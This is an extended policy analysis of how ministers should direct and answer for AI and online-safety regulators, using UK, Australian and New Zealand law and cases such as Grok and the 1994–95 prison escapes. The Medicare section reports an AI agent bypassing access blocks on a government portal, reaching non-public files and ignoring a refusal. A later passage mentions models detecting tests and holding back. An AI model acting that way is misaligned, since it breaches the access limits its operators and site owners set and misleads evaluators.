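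A minister can also state priorities and leave the regulator to decide how to act on them. Under the Online Safety Act, the minister must give Ofcom at least 40 days to comment on a draft statement of priorities. The minister then lays the draft before Parliament and waits another 40 days, during which either House can reject it. Once the statement is final, Part 7 of the Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* (2024), obliges Ofcom to have regard to it. Ofcom must normally publish, within 40 days, what it proposes to do, and then a yearly review of what it has done. The minister finalised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025) on 2 July 2025.

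The procedure makes clear who should answer which questions. Parliament can ask the minister why they chose these priorities over others, and ask Ofcom what it did about them. However, the procedure is slow. A minister who used the same steps for an AI regulator would need at least 80 days, and more if Parliament were in recess. The minister also cannot normally amend a statement within five years, although there are exceptions for a general election and for a significant change in government policy. The second exception is broad because the government decides when its policy has changed.

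General directions are binding or nearly binding. In New Zealand, a minister must consult the body, sign a written direction, publish it in the official Gazette and present it to the House. If the direction has no expiry date, the minister must review it after five years. The questions the House can ask afterwards depend on the type of body. If a Crown agent follows a minister's direction to put biological risks first, the minister answers for that order of priorities. An autonomous Crown entity may seriously consider the same direction and decide otherwise, but must then justify its choice. The minister responsible for an independent Crown entity usually cannot give the direction at all, so members can only ask whether the law should allow it.

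A minister's control over a public body depends on the type of body and on whether statute makes some of its functions independent, according to New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). An AI regulator could therefore be a Crown agent, bound to follow government policy on acceptable risk, and still reach its findings on individual models without direction from the minister.

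Australia relies much more on the act that sets up each body. Under the Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act 2001, the minister may give the companies regulator written directions about policies and priorities, but not about a particular case. A law on public finances, the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, lets the finance minister order legally separate public bodies to apply a general government policy. Members who examine the bill for the AI regulator will need to look for its directions clause, because the general law does not set the limits of the sponsoring minister's power to direct the regulator.

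Codes of practice involve ministers more closely in the technical content of regulation. A code describes measures that companies can take to meet a general duty, and for frontier AI it might list the tests a developer should run before releasing a model. Part 3 of the Online Safety Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, treats a company that follows the relevant code as having met its duty, so anyone who can change the code can change what the law requires in practice.

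Ofcom drafts the codes and sends them to the minister, who must either lay them before Parliament or direct Ofcom to modify them. The minister may order changes to meet an international obligation, or for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations, but may not require a code to recommend a particular measure. The minister must normally publish the direction with reasons. If publication would harm security, public safety or foreign relations, the minister must still tell Parliament that the direction exists, what kind of code it concerns and why it is secret.

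Both Houses usually have to approve a code that the minister has changed. But if the code covers terrorism or child sexual abuse and the minister changed it for reasons of national security or public safety, it takes effect unless one of the Houses votes against it. Ministers would probably give the same reasons for changing a code on frontier AI, so it matters which procedure an AI bill copies. The minister can also send a draft back more than once, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for laying it before Parliament. Members should therefore ask how long the minister kept a draft as well as what the minister changed.

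A minister who directs a regulator in a specific case takes charge of that case. The New Zealand act gives ministers no power to require a particular action or result for a particular person, and the Public Service Commission repeats this limit in its guidance to them. If a New Zealand AI regulator fined a developer, the House could not sensibly ask the minister why he had allowed the fine, but it could ask whether he had privately tried to influence the regulator, since a private request would not appear in the Gazette. Australia's act for the companies regulator gives the minister a narrow power to direct it to investigate a particular matter in the public interest. A minister who uses such a power owes the legislature as full an explanation as if he had given an official an explicit order.

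A minister can use emergency powers quickly, against a named company, with little scrutiny beforehand. Section 175 of the Online Safety Act applies in "special circumstances", when the minister has reasonable grounds for believing that there is a threat to public health or safety, or to national security. The minister can direct Ofcom to make one company, or all of them, state publicly what they are doing about the threat. Ofcom can demand information from the companies at the same time. The minister can also tell Ofcom to prioritise certain aims for a set period in its media literacy work, which helps the public to judge what they find online. The section gives the minister no power to close a service.

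While the Act was still a bill, the foundation Carnegie UK (2023) objected that this power was not limited to emergencies and could target individual companies. *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2023) objected more broadly to ministers interfering in Ofcom's daily work. The narrower criticism still applies to the Act as passed. The section does not mention emergencies, and the minister need not lay the direction before Parliament. The minister must publish reasons if the threat is to health or safety, but not if it is to national security.

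An emergency power over frontier AI would probably go further, for example by letting a minister stop the release of a model. Parliament could not question the minister in time to affect the decision, so it should insist on an expiry date and a report afterwards, in confidence if necessary.

### The Medicare portal incident

Australia had no frontier AI regulator when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. Australian ministers could not refer questions to an expert agency, so the incident is a useful test of how far their own powers extended.

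On 18 June the agent was researching public spending on medicine, as part of what OpenAI called an internal evaluation. It visited the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a stand-alone website where researchers find aggregate figures about Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent began with a routine request for statistics. When the site blocked some of the information, the agent got around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* adds that it wrote files to an internal server. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports the Prime Minister as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information.

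OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, while reviewing its agents' activity. It had begun the review partly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare, reported the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. Albanese told reporters in New York about the intrusion on 24 September, Australian time.

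Ministers answer most fully for the portal's security, because the government owned and ran it. The portal was old, and after the intrusion Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site. Members could ask why this had not happened earlier, whether anyone had warned her about the portal, and how much a replacement would have cost. They could also ask why nobody in government noticed the intrusion in the twelve weeks before OpenAI's message. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reported that officials were also looking into this.

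Ministers can decide whether someone keeps track of old systems across the government, though no minister could be expected to know the condition of one statistics website. iTnews reported that the Department of Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. Members can fairly ask when officials last did something similar, and whether it covered the website.

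Ministers also answer for the absence of a legal duty on AI developers to report such incidents by a deadline. Only the government was in a good position to propose one. Such a duty could not have prevented the intrusion in June, however, and OpenAI could not have reported it before noticing it. At best, if OpenAI discovered the intrusion at the very start of August, the government would have learned of it about forty days sooner. A duty to monitor agents closely might have done more good than a duty to report.

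OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox. Albanese was right to complain about the delay, and a company of that size could have telephoned someone. But the AI Safety Institute had been at work since early in the year, and ministers can reasonably be asked whether it had given the main developers a contact for urgent warnings, which they could have provided without a new act.

From 10 September, ministers answer for their own conduct. Services Australia took five days to alert the Signals Directorate, and the public waited two weeks to be told. Two weeks may have been reasonable, since investigators had to establish what the agent had touched before anyone could describe it accurately. Parliament would still want to know why it heard the news from a press conference in New York and when the message first reached a minister, which the published timeline leaves out. HeadTopics' *Australia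 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news story, reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the company's notice. Marles can tell the House what they discussed but cannot answer for anything Altman chose not to mention.

The government published the recommendations of its rapid review but not the full report. Information Age reported that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. That may justify withholding technical details. But Marles has cited the same report as evidence that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections" and that the public should feel confident. Ministers who rely on an unpublished report to reassure people should at least let a committee read it in private.

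Some parts of the affair lay outside ministers' powers. Ministers had not tested or approved the agent, and they could not have made OpenAI discover its behaviour sooner. Albanese could pass on what the company had told him, but only OpenAI could explain why its agent ignored a refusal. Members of a parliamentary inquiry questioned the company directly in October. Ministers also do not answer for state governments' systems. The agent had visited two state websites and another federal one, although Marles said those visits appeared normal and involved only public information.

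Criminal enforcement was also partly outside their control. The Australian Federal Police told the independent member Kate Chaney that it had opened no investigation and had received no formal report of a crime. Ministers do not choose whom the police investigate, but they can say whether any government body considered making a report, since the government was the victim. HeadTopics reported that the agent broke no current law, but Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked him about this in November. If ministers believe the law did not cover the intrusion, they should say so, because they can propose a change.

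### Australia's change of course

In December 2025 the Australian government decided against a separate AI law. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) reports that Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton announced on 2 December that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. They set aside A$29.9 million for the AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* to a Senate inquiry also supported building on existing law.

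Ministers had received a relevant warning by then. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from that August, reported that 80 per cent of the experts surveyed judged the government's measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents inadequate. Ministers were entitled to treat the figure with some caution because a campaign group published it, but it concerned exactly the kind of event that happened ten months later.

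The December decision did not cause the Medicare incident. Even if ministers had announced a regulator that month, it would hardly have been operating by June, given that the standards they announced in July 2026 are not due in parliament until 2027. Ministers answer for whether the decision was reasonable given what they knew at the time. They argued that existing regulators already understood their sectors and that the new institute could supply the missing expertise. This was a respectable argument for harms such as faulty medical software, which a health regulator can deal with. It was weaker for a general-purpose agent that could enter any website, because no sector regulator was responsible for the company that built it.

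The government began changing its policy before it knew about the portal. On 10 July, Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) quoted Charlton as saying that the government would pursue AI safety through "every relevant agency and regulator", with new powers where necessary. Five days later, in a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese called AI a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media. Matulionyte's *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* (2026) names the Office of AI and the national standards as the main parts of his plan. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) adds that the government published its consumer safety priorities on 20 July, and that both houses appointed the joint select committee on AI on 20 August.

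Ministers had decided to legislate before the incident, so it cannot explain that decision. It may explain why, by 10 November, they wanted a dedicated regulator rather than sharing the work among existing ones. Public pressure had also grown by then. When reporters asked about the American midterm elections, Albanese replied that AI companies would lack community support without a "social licence".

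Parliament should not treat a change of policy as an admission of fault. Ministers who expect to be punished for changing their minds will defend a bad decision for longer, and in this field they will often have to revise decisions that were reasonable a year earlier. But they should explain what changed. Albanese described the direct effects of the intrusion as minor and said that similar failures elsewhere could be more serious. That is a good argument for a regulator, but it was also available in December 2025, and members can ask him why his government did not accept it then.

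## The line between policy direction and day-to-day supervision

Policy direction means setting a regulator's aims, priorities and resources, and the level of risk it should accept. Day-to-day supervision means applying the rules to particular companies, models and incidents. For example, a minister who tells an AI regulator to prioritize biological weapons over fraud is giving policy direction, while an official who finds a weakness in a developer's security plan is supervising. Ministers answer for their policy and the regulator's head answers for supervision, so a legislature needs to know which kind of decision it is examining.

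After a failure, ministers have every reason to call it operational, while the regulator would rather blame the policy or the budget. Neither is a good judge of where the fault lies, so it helps to have settled the line between policy and supervision beforehand. There are four obvious ways to draw it, and each works well except in a certain kind of case.

### General rules and particular cases

The simplest test is whether an instruction singles out a company. A minister may say how the regulator should treat every model that can write malicious software, but not how it should treat OpenAI's next model. The Australian and New Zealand limits on ministerial directions rest largely on this distinction. A minister who must write one rule for all companies cannot easily use it to reward a friend or punish a critic. A committee can also usually read the instruction to check that the minister kept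 to the limit.

The test is harder to apply to frontier AI because so few companies make the models. Suppose one developer is about to release a model that took twice as much computing power to train as any before it, and the minister directs the regulator to hold back for three months all models above the old record. The direction doesn't name the developer, but its model is the only one affected. The minister may have an excellent reason, but members should question the direction as they would an order about that company.

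A decision about one model can also settle a question for the whole industry. When a regulator first decides, for example, whether a developer may publish the weights of a model that finds unknown flaws in software, other developers will base their plans on the decision. If ministers may give only general directions and have not addressed published weights, the regulator will have made the policy by deciding the case.

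### Ends and means

Another approach is for ministers to set the goals and the regulator to decide how to meet them. Carnegie UK Trust's *The role of the state* applied this to the codes of practice for online platforms, arguing that the government should be able to point out a national security problem but Ofcom should decide how to resolve it. This makes good use of what each side knows. A minister may learn from the intelligence services that a hostile state is using AI agents against hospitals, which a regulator could hardly find out by itself. But the minister will know much less about whether identity checks, usage limits or retraining the model would stop the attacks.

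The means of achieving a policy goal can sacrifice something people value as much as the goal itself. Parliament wants to keep children away from online pornography, and websites do this by checking users' ages, but the checks make adults hand over personal data. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, discussed this trade-off in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Ofcom had listed seven methods of checking age that could be highly effective. Breeze compared the checks to a fence and asked how high it needed to be, given that some children will get round it with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. He said Ofcom would not rush to restrict these networks, because they also protect privacy and security, including children's.

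Ofcom's position is reasonable, but how much privacy adults should give up to protect children is a political question. An AI regulator would face similar questions. It could reduce the misuse of a model by delaying its release, which would cost the developer money, or by making the developer check every user's identity, which would take some privacy from millions of people. A minister who asks only for "less misuse" leaves that choice to the regulator and should have to defend doing so.

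### Values and facts

A better division is for ministers to make the value judgements and the regulator to make the findings of fact. In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a model now or wait a month while it repairs a weakness in the safeguards. The regulator estimates a 2% chance of serious misuse if the developer releases the model without the repair. Having the model a month earlier is worth 1 unit to society, in research, convenience and revenue.

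The expected harm of early release is the chance of misuse, 0.02, multiplied by the harm misuse would do. Early release gains 1 unit, so it is better than delay only if misuse would do less than 50 units of harm. If misuse would do 40 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 units, and early release is better. If it would do 100 units, the expected harm is 2 units, and delay is better.

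Whether the right figure is 40 or 100 depends on how much a country should give up to avoid a disaster. No test of the model could settle that, and voters can reasonably expect some influence over it. The 2% depends on what the model can do and who is likely to attack it, and a minister has no special insight into either. Valuing the harm is therefore policy, and estimating the 2% is supervision. If the regulator releases the model on the lower valuation and the disaster happens, the minister who set the valuation has to defend it, even though an official made the decision to release.

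The division also helps a legislature see which disagreement matters. Suppose the evidence supports any estimate from 1% to 4%. If the minister sets the harm at 100 units, the expected harm is 1 to 4 units. Release then never does better than delay, so members who object to the delay should argue with the minister about that figure. If the minister sets the harm at 40 units, the expected harm is 0.4 to 1.6 units. The decision then depends on the estimate, so members would do better to question the testers.

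They should also question the assumption that a month's delay removes the danger. If the repair only halved the chance of misuse, delay would avoid 1 unit of expected harm at the higher valuation but cause a loss of 1 unit, so it would be no better or worse than not delaying. The regulator is accountable for judging how well the repair works, because that is a question of fact.

British regulators do not generally make decisions of this kind. At the same hearing as Breeze, witnesses from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they had no power to refuse approval to a new AI product. Narayan, the AI minister, said in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that in most areas regulators assess compliance after release. A regulator that could delay models would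 therefore have to decide how to value the harm much more directly than existing regulators do.

### How values get into the technical work

To arrive at the 2% figure, someone had to choose a test, set a pass mark and decide how to interpret an unclear result. Each of these choices involves a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

Choosing how to test a model requires technical expertise, but it also determines which attackers the public is protected from. Testers can check whether the model would help a complete beginner make a dangerous virus, or whether it would help a trained biologist. They can spend an afternoon or a month trying to get past its safeguards.

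The pass mark looks even more technical. Any test will clear some dangerous models and hold back some safe ones, and a stricter pass mark clears fewer dangerous models but holds back more safe ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, far more than a frontier AI regulator is likely to see, suppose 20 would lead to serious misuse if released immediately. A lenient mark might clear 4 of these 20 and needlessly delay 49 of the 980 safe models, while a strict mark might clear only 1 of the 20 but needlessly delay 294 safe models.

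The strict mark therefore prevents 3 more disasters and delays 248 more models, including the 3 dangerous ones. If each delay does 1 unit of harm, the strict mark is better only when a disaster does more than about 83 units (248 divided by 3). The regulator should use the lenient mark if the minister puts the harm of a disaster at 40 units, and the strict mark if the minister puts it at 100. An engineer who picks a pass mark without knowing the minister's valuation is in effect deciding how bad a disaster is compared with a delay.

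A model may fail to complete a dangerous task because it cannot do it, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it detected the test and held back. If the testers cannot tell which, someone has to decide whether doubt counts for or against release. Counting it against release burdens developers and their customers, while counting it in favour leaves everyone else bearing the risk. Ministers can set a rule for this in advance, but only the testers can judge whether a particular result is in doubt.

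The steps can be assigned as follows:

| Step | Who decides | What the other side contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the harms and valuing them | Minister | The regulator explains what each harm would involve |
| Valuing earlier release | Minister | The regulator reports what developers and users say they would lose |
| Choosing the test | Regulator | The minister has said which harms and attackers matter most |
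| Setting the pass mark | Regulator, within a balance of errors that the minister has approved | The minister sees how many models each mark would wrongly clear or delay |
| Saying whether doubt counts for or against release | Minister, in advance and for all developers | The regulator explains how often results are unclear |
| Running the test and estimating the chance of misuse | Regulator | Nothing from the minister |
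| Reading an unclear result | Regulator | Nothing beyond the minister's general rule on doubt |
| Deciding on the model | Regulator | Nothing beyond the values already set |

A minister who values the harm before anyone knows which model comes next is setting policy. Once the regulator has reported its 2%, however, choosing between 40 and 100 is the same as choosing between release and delay, so the minister would be deciding the case while appearing only to state a value. A revised valuation should therefore apply from the next model onwards, unless the minister is willing to use an emergency power and defend the decision as an emergency measure.

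The regulator can cheat too. At a valuation of 40 units, the decision changes when the estimated chance of misuse reaches 2.5%, so officials who want to delay a model need only raise their estimate from 2% to 3%. They should record the estimate and the evidence for it before anyone works out which decision it supports.

Ministers probably won't announce that a biological attack is worth 100 units, because few would keep their jobs after saying so. But a minister can choose between two pass marks after seeing the effects of each, or set the highest chance of misuse that the regulator may accept. Either choice implies a value for the harm without the minister having to state it. If the minister refuses to choose, the regulator has to, and it should publish the assumption it used. Some people would be content with that, including the chair of the UK Parliament's human rights committee, who said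 the AI regulator the committee proposes should "set policy". But voters could not remove the officials who then chose the level of risk.

### Published and private instructions

These three tests concern what a minister asks for, while a fourth concerns how the minister asks. Under this test, a minister may say almost anything to a regulator if it is published, but nothing in private that is meant to change a decision.

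Requiring ministers to publish their instructions avoids the need to classify each one first. When an instruction mixes values and facts, as a pass mark does, publication lets legislators, developers and courts see what the minister did and argue about whether it was proper. Ministers who must publish also tend to ask for less. Prompt publication matters too, because critics can object while the outcome is still open. Woods and colleagues welcomed a change to the Online Safety Bill under which ministers' directions to Ofcom would be published when they were made, rather than only after Ofcom had finished with them.

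But publicity does not make interference proper. If a minister declared on television that a regulator must fine a named company, the company would still have lost its fair hearing. And some private communication is legitimate, such as a warning from an intelligence agency that thieves are trying to steal a model's weights. Most instructions should be published, but publication should not be the test that separates policy direction from day-to-day supervision.

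### The prison escapes of 1994 and 1995

Britain's best-known dispute about this line concerned prisons. In September 1994 six prisoners, five of them IRA members, escaped from the special secure unit at Whitemoor in Cambridgeshire and were free for a few hours. In January 1995 three dangerous prisoners escaped from Parkhurst, on the Isle of Wight, and were free for five days.

The Prison Service became an executive agency in 1993. Its framework document gave day-to-day management to the director general, Derek Lewis, who had come from business. The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, would not normally get involved, but he could expect Lewis to consult him on operational matters that might cause grave public or parliamentary concern. That exception covered almost any serious escape, so the division between their roles was weakest in the cases where they were most likely to disagree.

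General Sir John Learmont's report on Parkhurst, published in October 1995, severely criticised how the service was run. Howard dismissed Lewis on the grounds that the failures were operational, and told the Commons that the report had not found that any of his own policy decisions caused the escape, directly or indirectly. Lewis disputed this and sued, and the government settled.

Howard had a fair case on the general-and-particular test, because he had given no order that let anybody out. His case is weaker on the test of values and facts. Decisions about how much property dangerous prisoners may keep, how thoroughly staff search them and how much to spend on alarms all involve balancing security, decent treatment and cost. Sir John Woodcock's earlier inquiry into Whitemoor had recommended limiting the volume of prisoners' possessions, because the quantity made searching difficult. Whether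 to set such a limit is a policy question, but the lack of one shows up as a bad search on a particular day, which looks like an operational failure.

Howard was also more involved in running the prisons than his defence suggested. Learmont found that the service had sent ministers more than 1,000 documents in 83 working days. After Parkhurst, Howard wanted Lewis to suspend the prison's governor, John Marriott, at once, but Lewis preferred to move him to other work, and did so. Lewis later said that Howard had put him under heavy pressure and had raised the possibility of overruling him. Howard said that he had no right to instruct Lewis and had not done so. In a 1997 television interview, Jeremy Paxman repeatedly asked Howard whether he had threatened to overrule Lewis, and did not get a straight answer.

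The suspension of one official is about as specific a question as a minister can take up. Howard may well have stayed within the framework document, since he gave a strong opinion but no order. But ministers who involve themselves this closely cannot fairly disclaim responsibility when the service fails. Howard owed the Commons an account of what he had asked for, what he had read, and what Lewis had told him about the state of the prisons, and members needed to hear from Lewis as well. The same would apply to a minister who asked for weekly reports on one AI model's tests and then called a missed result an operational matter.

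### Grok and Ofcom

In January 2026 the pressure was public. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, his social media platform. Around the new year users got it to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Ofcom enforces X's duties under the Online Safety Act.

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain what it had done to comply. By Tuesday, according to The Independent's *Kendall calls on Musk’s X to take urgent action over ‘appalling’ deepfakes* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told X to deal with the problem urgently and had backed Ofcom to take "any enforcement action" it judged necessary. On Friday she made a stronger statement in DSIT's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026), saying she expected Ofcom to use its full legal powers and give an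 update "in days not weeks". She added that Ofcom would have the government's full support if it decided to block the service.

X met Ofcom's deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. That afternoon, Kendall told the House of Commons that the government expected a timetable as soon as possible and that the investigation "must not take months and months" (*Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). Reuters' *UK tech minister welcomes Ofcom's investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) quotes her as saying that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay".

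Backbenchers were blunter. In Hansard's *Social Media* (2026), Emily Darlington, a Labour member, asked whether Kendall agreed with people who wanted real action by the end of the week and would otherwise think Ofcom's leadership was failing. Kendall replied that Ofcom needed to act, "and swiftly". Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative, asked her to discuss with Ofcom whether X had properly assessed the risks of its service. She agreed and said she had not seen X's reply to Ofcom but would ask to see it.

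Kendall had no evident power to require any of this. Part 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* does not let a minister start an investigation, hurry it or decide its outcome, and she did not claim otherwise in her statement. The emergency power in section 175 would at most have let her direct Ofcom to make X explain itself publicly.

The Act does offer a slower, more general route. Section 176 lets the minister issue guidance on how Ofcom exercises its functions, after consulting Ofcom. The minister must publish the guidance and lay it before Parliament, and Ofcom must have regard to it even when deciding whether to use a power. Carnegie UK called this "tactical guidance" and wanted it removed from the bill because it feared for Ofcom's independence. A minister who thinks enforcement is too slow could use the guidance to say how quickly Ofcom should normally deal with images of child abuse,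 whichever company is involved. It would be a poor tool for an emergency, since the minister can normally revise the guidance only once every three years.

So Kendall was expressing an opinion, though as someone with a good deal of influence. Most of what she said was defensible. She spoke in public, took questions for about an hour, and left Ofcom and the courts to decide whether to block X. Ministers are supposed to make value judgements about how urgently the country should treat the sexual abuse of women and children.

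Her request for speed in one named case was harder to justify. Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms in less than a year, and staff who hurry one case have less time for the others. Julia Lopez, the Conservative spokeswoman, warned in the debate that regulators with finite resources might be diverted from "the most abhorrent and dangerous crimes". A minister can properly say that this type of abuse should take priority, but the order in which the regulator handles cases involving it should depend on the evidence in each.

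Kendall also told the House that the images were illegal and that X must be held accountable. Even if the images were illegal, Ofcom still had to decide whether X had done enough to assess the risk, prevent the images from spreading and take them down. Members sometimes treated these two questions as one. When a minister does so, the company has a ground for arguing later that the regulator decided under instruction. Kendall's most doubtful step was asking to see X's reply. Judging X's compliance was Ofcom's job, and if she wanted to know whether the law had gaps, her officials could have asked Ofcom for a summary.

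It is hard to say whether the pressure had any effect. Ofcom had approached X before any of the statements described here, and it opened the investigation on the first working day after its own deadline. On 15 January, Ofcom reported that X claimed to have introduced measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of people. X may have been responding to Ofcom, to ministers, to the threat of new laws or to the temporary bans in Indonesia and Malaysia.

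The pressure did not produce a quick result. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that such investigations typically take months, that it would not provide a running commentary, and that its decisions would hold up only if the process was fair. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as still open. Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content after X repaired a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom said it would next decide whether X had complied, and that X would have a full opportunity to respond to any provisional finding against it. Nine months does amount to "months and months", but Parliament required Ofcom, through the Act, to hear the company before reaching a final decision.

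The better questions in the debate were about the minister's own powers. Wright asked whether Ofcom should be able to obtain something like an injunction, so that it could act urgently before finishing a case. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked whether Ofcom had the resources to take on big technology companies. Both are matters of policy, as is the scope of the Act. Ofcom found that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because the Act covers only some chatbots. It said that any change was for the government and Parliament. Kendall acknowledged gaps of this kind and said she was prepared to legislate.

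Members could also have held her to her own dates. She told the House that a new offence of creating such images would come into force that week. Ofcom later gave the date as 6 February.

### Pressure that leaves no record

The Grok episode is easy to examine because Kendall said so much in public. Ministers usually apply informal pressure in private, through a telephone call, a remark at the end of a meeting, or silence when the regulator's head mentions reappointment. They need not ask for anything improper, because a remark such as "I do hope this won't drag on" may be an idle comment or a strong hint.

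Contact between ministers and regulators can be proper. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the AI Security Institute often speaks to Ofcom, "as do I", to try to make sure that Ofcom uses its functions appropriately, including while companies are designing their systems. An AI minister who never spoke to Ofcom would be negligent. But the committee did not ask whether he had talked about chatbots in general or about X in particular, and it had no other way of knowing.

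The usual remedy is to require ministers to put directions in writing, give reasons and lay them before the legislature. A written direction records what the minister asked for, so nobody has to reconstruct it two years later from competing memories, as happened with Howard and Lewis. The reasons show whether the minister relied on a value, such as the special importance of protecting children, or on a judgment about the facts that was the regulator's to make. Laying the direction before members gives them a date and a text to ask about.

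The requirement protects the regulator most if the act also lets it ignore any ministerial wish not expressed in this form. If a minister telephones, the chief executive can then ask for a written direction. Ministers who would be embarrassed to sign one will usually drop the subject, and those who do sign will have to defend the direction in public.

A formal procedure can push ministers towards informal methods, because a hint is quicker and carries less risk. Legislatures can make hints riskier by requiring the regulator to keep a register of every approach from a minister or a minister's private office about an open case, and to publish the entries when the case closes. A committee can also ask the minister and the regulator's head, on separate occasions, whether anyone in government expressed a view on the case before the decision. Neither will know what the other has said, and a minister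 who knowingly gives a false answer is expected to offer to resign.

Such a register should cover only contacts with ministers and their advisers, because they are the ones who can reward or punish the regulator. If AI testers in government had to log every conversation with the regulator's engineers, they would talk less, and a warning about a dangerous model might arrive late. Committees should also publish their own approaches to the regulator. On the Friday when Kendall asked for an update within days, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Ofcom's chief executive about Grok. The committee published the letter, *Correspondence from Chair to Chief Executive of Ofcom* (2026), on the parliamentary website the same day.

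The other difficulty is secrecy, because some directions about frontier AI will rest on intelligence that the government cannot publish, and "national security" is easy to interpret too broadly. Carnegie UK Trust complained that the draft online safety law gave Parliament no apparent control over what ministers did on grounds of public safety or national security. A reasonable compromise would be for the minister to tell Parliament at once that a secret direction exists, as ministers already must for Ofcom's codes, and to show the text and the reasons to a committee whose members the minister does not choose. The committee should see fresh reasons before the minister renews the direction.

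## How independent of ministers the regulator should be

How much a minister's hint influences a regulator depends largely on what else the minister controls. A chief executive whose job and budget are safe can ignore a remark like "I do hope this won't drag on". It is more useful to ask separately who controls a regulator's appointments, money, rules and rulings than to treat independence as a single quantity, as people often do.

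### Four kinds of independence

A regulator is independent in appointment if ministers cannot appoint and dismiss its head at will. It is independent in budget if ministers cannot use its funding to punish it. It is independent in rule-making if it can write detailed standards, such as the tests a developer must run, without a minister's consent. It is independent in individual decisions if no minister can decide or overrule what it does about a particular company or model.

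A body can have one of these without the others. The Bank of England has set interest rates without ministers since 1997, but the Chancellor sets its inflation target, and the government chooses nearly all the members of the committee that votes on rates. The Equality and Human Rights Commission decides which cases to take up, but ministers control its budget. That budget has not risen since 2012, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. After so many years of inflation, this amounts to a deep cut, which ministers could make without interfering in any case.

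An AI regulator funded by a levy on the industry would not have to negotiate its budget with the Treasury every year. But few companies build frontier models, so a handful would pay most of the levy, and they could press for cuts if they thought it was poor value. Parliament could reduce this problem by fixing the levy for several years, so that neither ministers nor companies could cut it after a decision they disliked.

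Independence in appointment probably matters most, since the other three are worth little without a head who dares to use them.

### Credible commitment and the democratic objection

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, made the best-known case for independent regulators in the 1990s, mainly with the European Union in mind. He argued that some policies work only if people expect them to last, and that elected politicians cannot make believable promises to keep them, because they may be voted out and will be tempted to make exceptions when a promise becomes inconvenient. A body that does not face elections, and whose priorities differ from the politicians', is less open to that temptation. Politicians who want people to believe a promise should therefore hand power over the policy to such a body, much as a property owner might hand property to a trustee.

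Suppose safeguards on a new model would cost the developer 5 units and spare the public 10 units of expected harm, but the developer leaves them out. The government can then hold the model back for repairs, which would cost the developer 12 units and its customers 3. At that point, a minister compares 15 units of cost with 10 units of expected harm and allows the release. A developer who foresees this won't pay for the safeguards, and the public bears 10 units of expected harm that 5 units of spending would have prevented. If the developer instead expects the government to hold the model back, it will spend 5 units to avoid losing 12. The safeguards are worth buying if the developer thinks the chance of being held back is above 5/12, or about 42%.

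The argument is weakest in claiming that an independent body would behave differently from a minister. A regulator that weighed the same considerations as the minister on the day of release would reach the same answer. It will hold firm only if it cares about its reputation with developers it will deal with again next year, or if the law forbids it to consider the downsides of a delay that the developer brought on itself. Independence makes concern for its reputation more likely, because a regulator's head usually stays in post longer than a minister, but does not guarantee it.

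The democratic objection is that voters cannot remove the people who make the commitment. Majone accepted that this limits what independent bodies should do. He thought they could legitimately pursue efficiency if statute set clear aims and courts checked their procedure, but that elected politicians should make decisions that mainly take from some people and give to others. Frontier AI rules involve a good deal of this redistribution. For example, releasing a model early benefits its developer and users but leaves some of the risk with people who never use it.

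This objection applies less to central banks because governments can give them a measurable target, such as 2% inflation. Nobody has an equivalent for AI safety, and the evidence changes so fast that a firm commitment may prove mistaken. These are strong reasons not to let a regulator choose its own aims. But it can still make individual decisions independently, provided that ministers set the acceptable risk beforehand and change it only for later models. Voters then keep their influence over the aim, and the developer cannot bargain over the case being decided.

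### Expertise and capture

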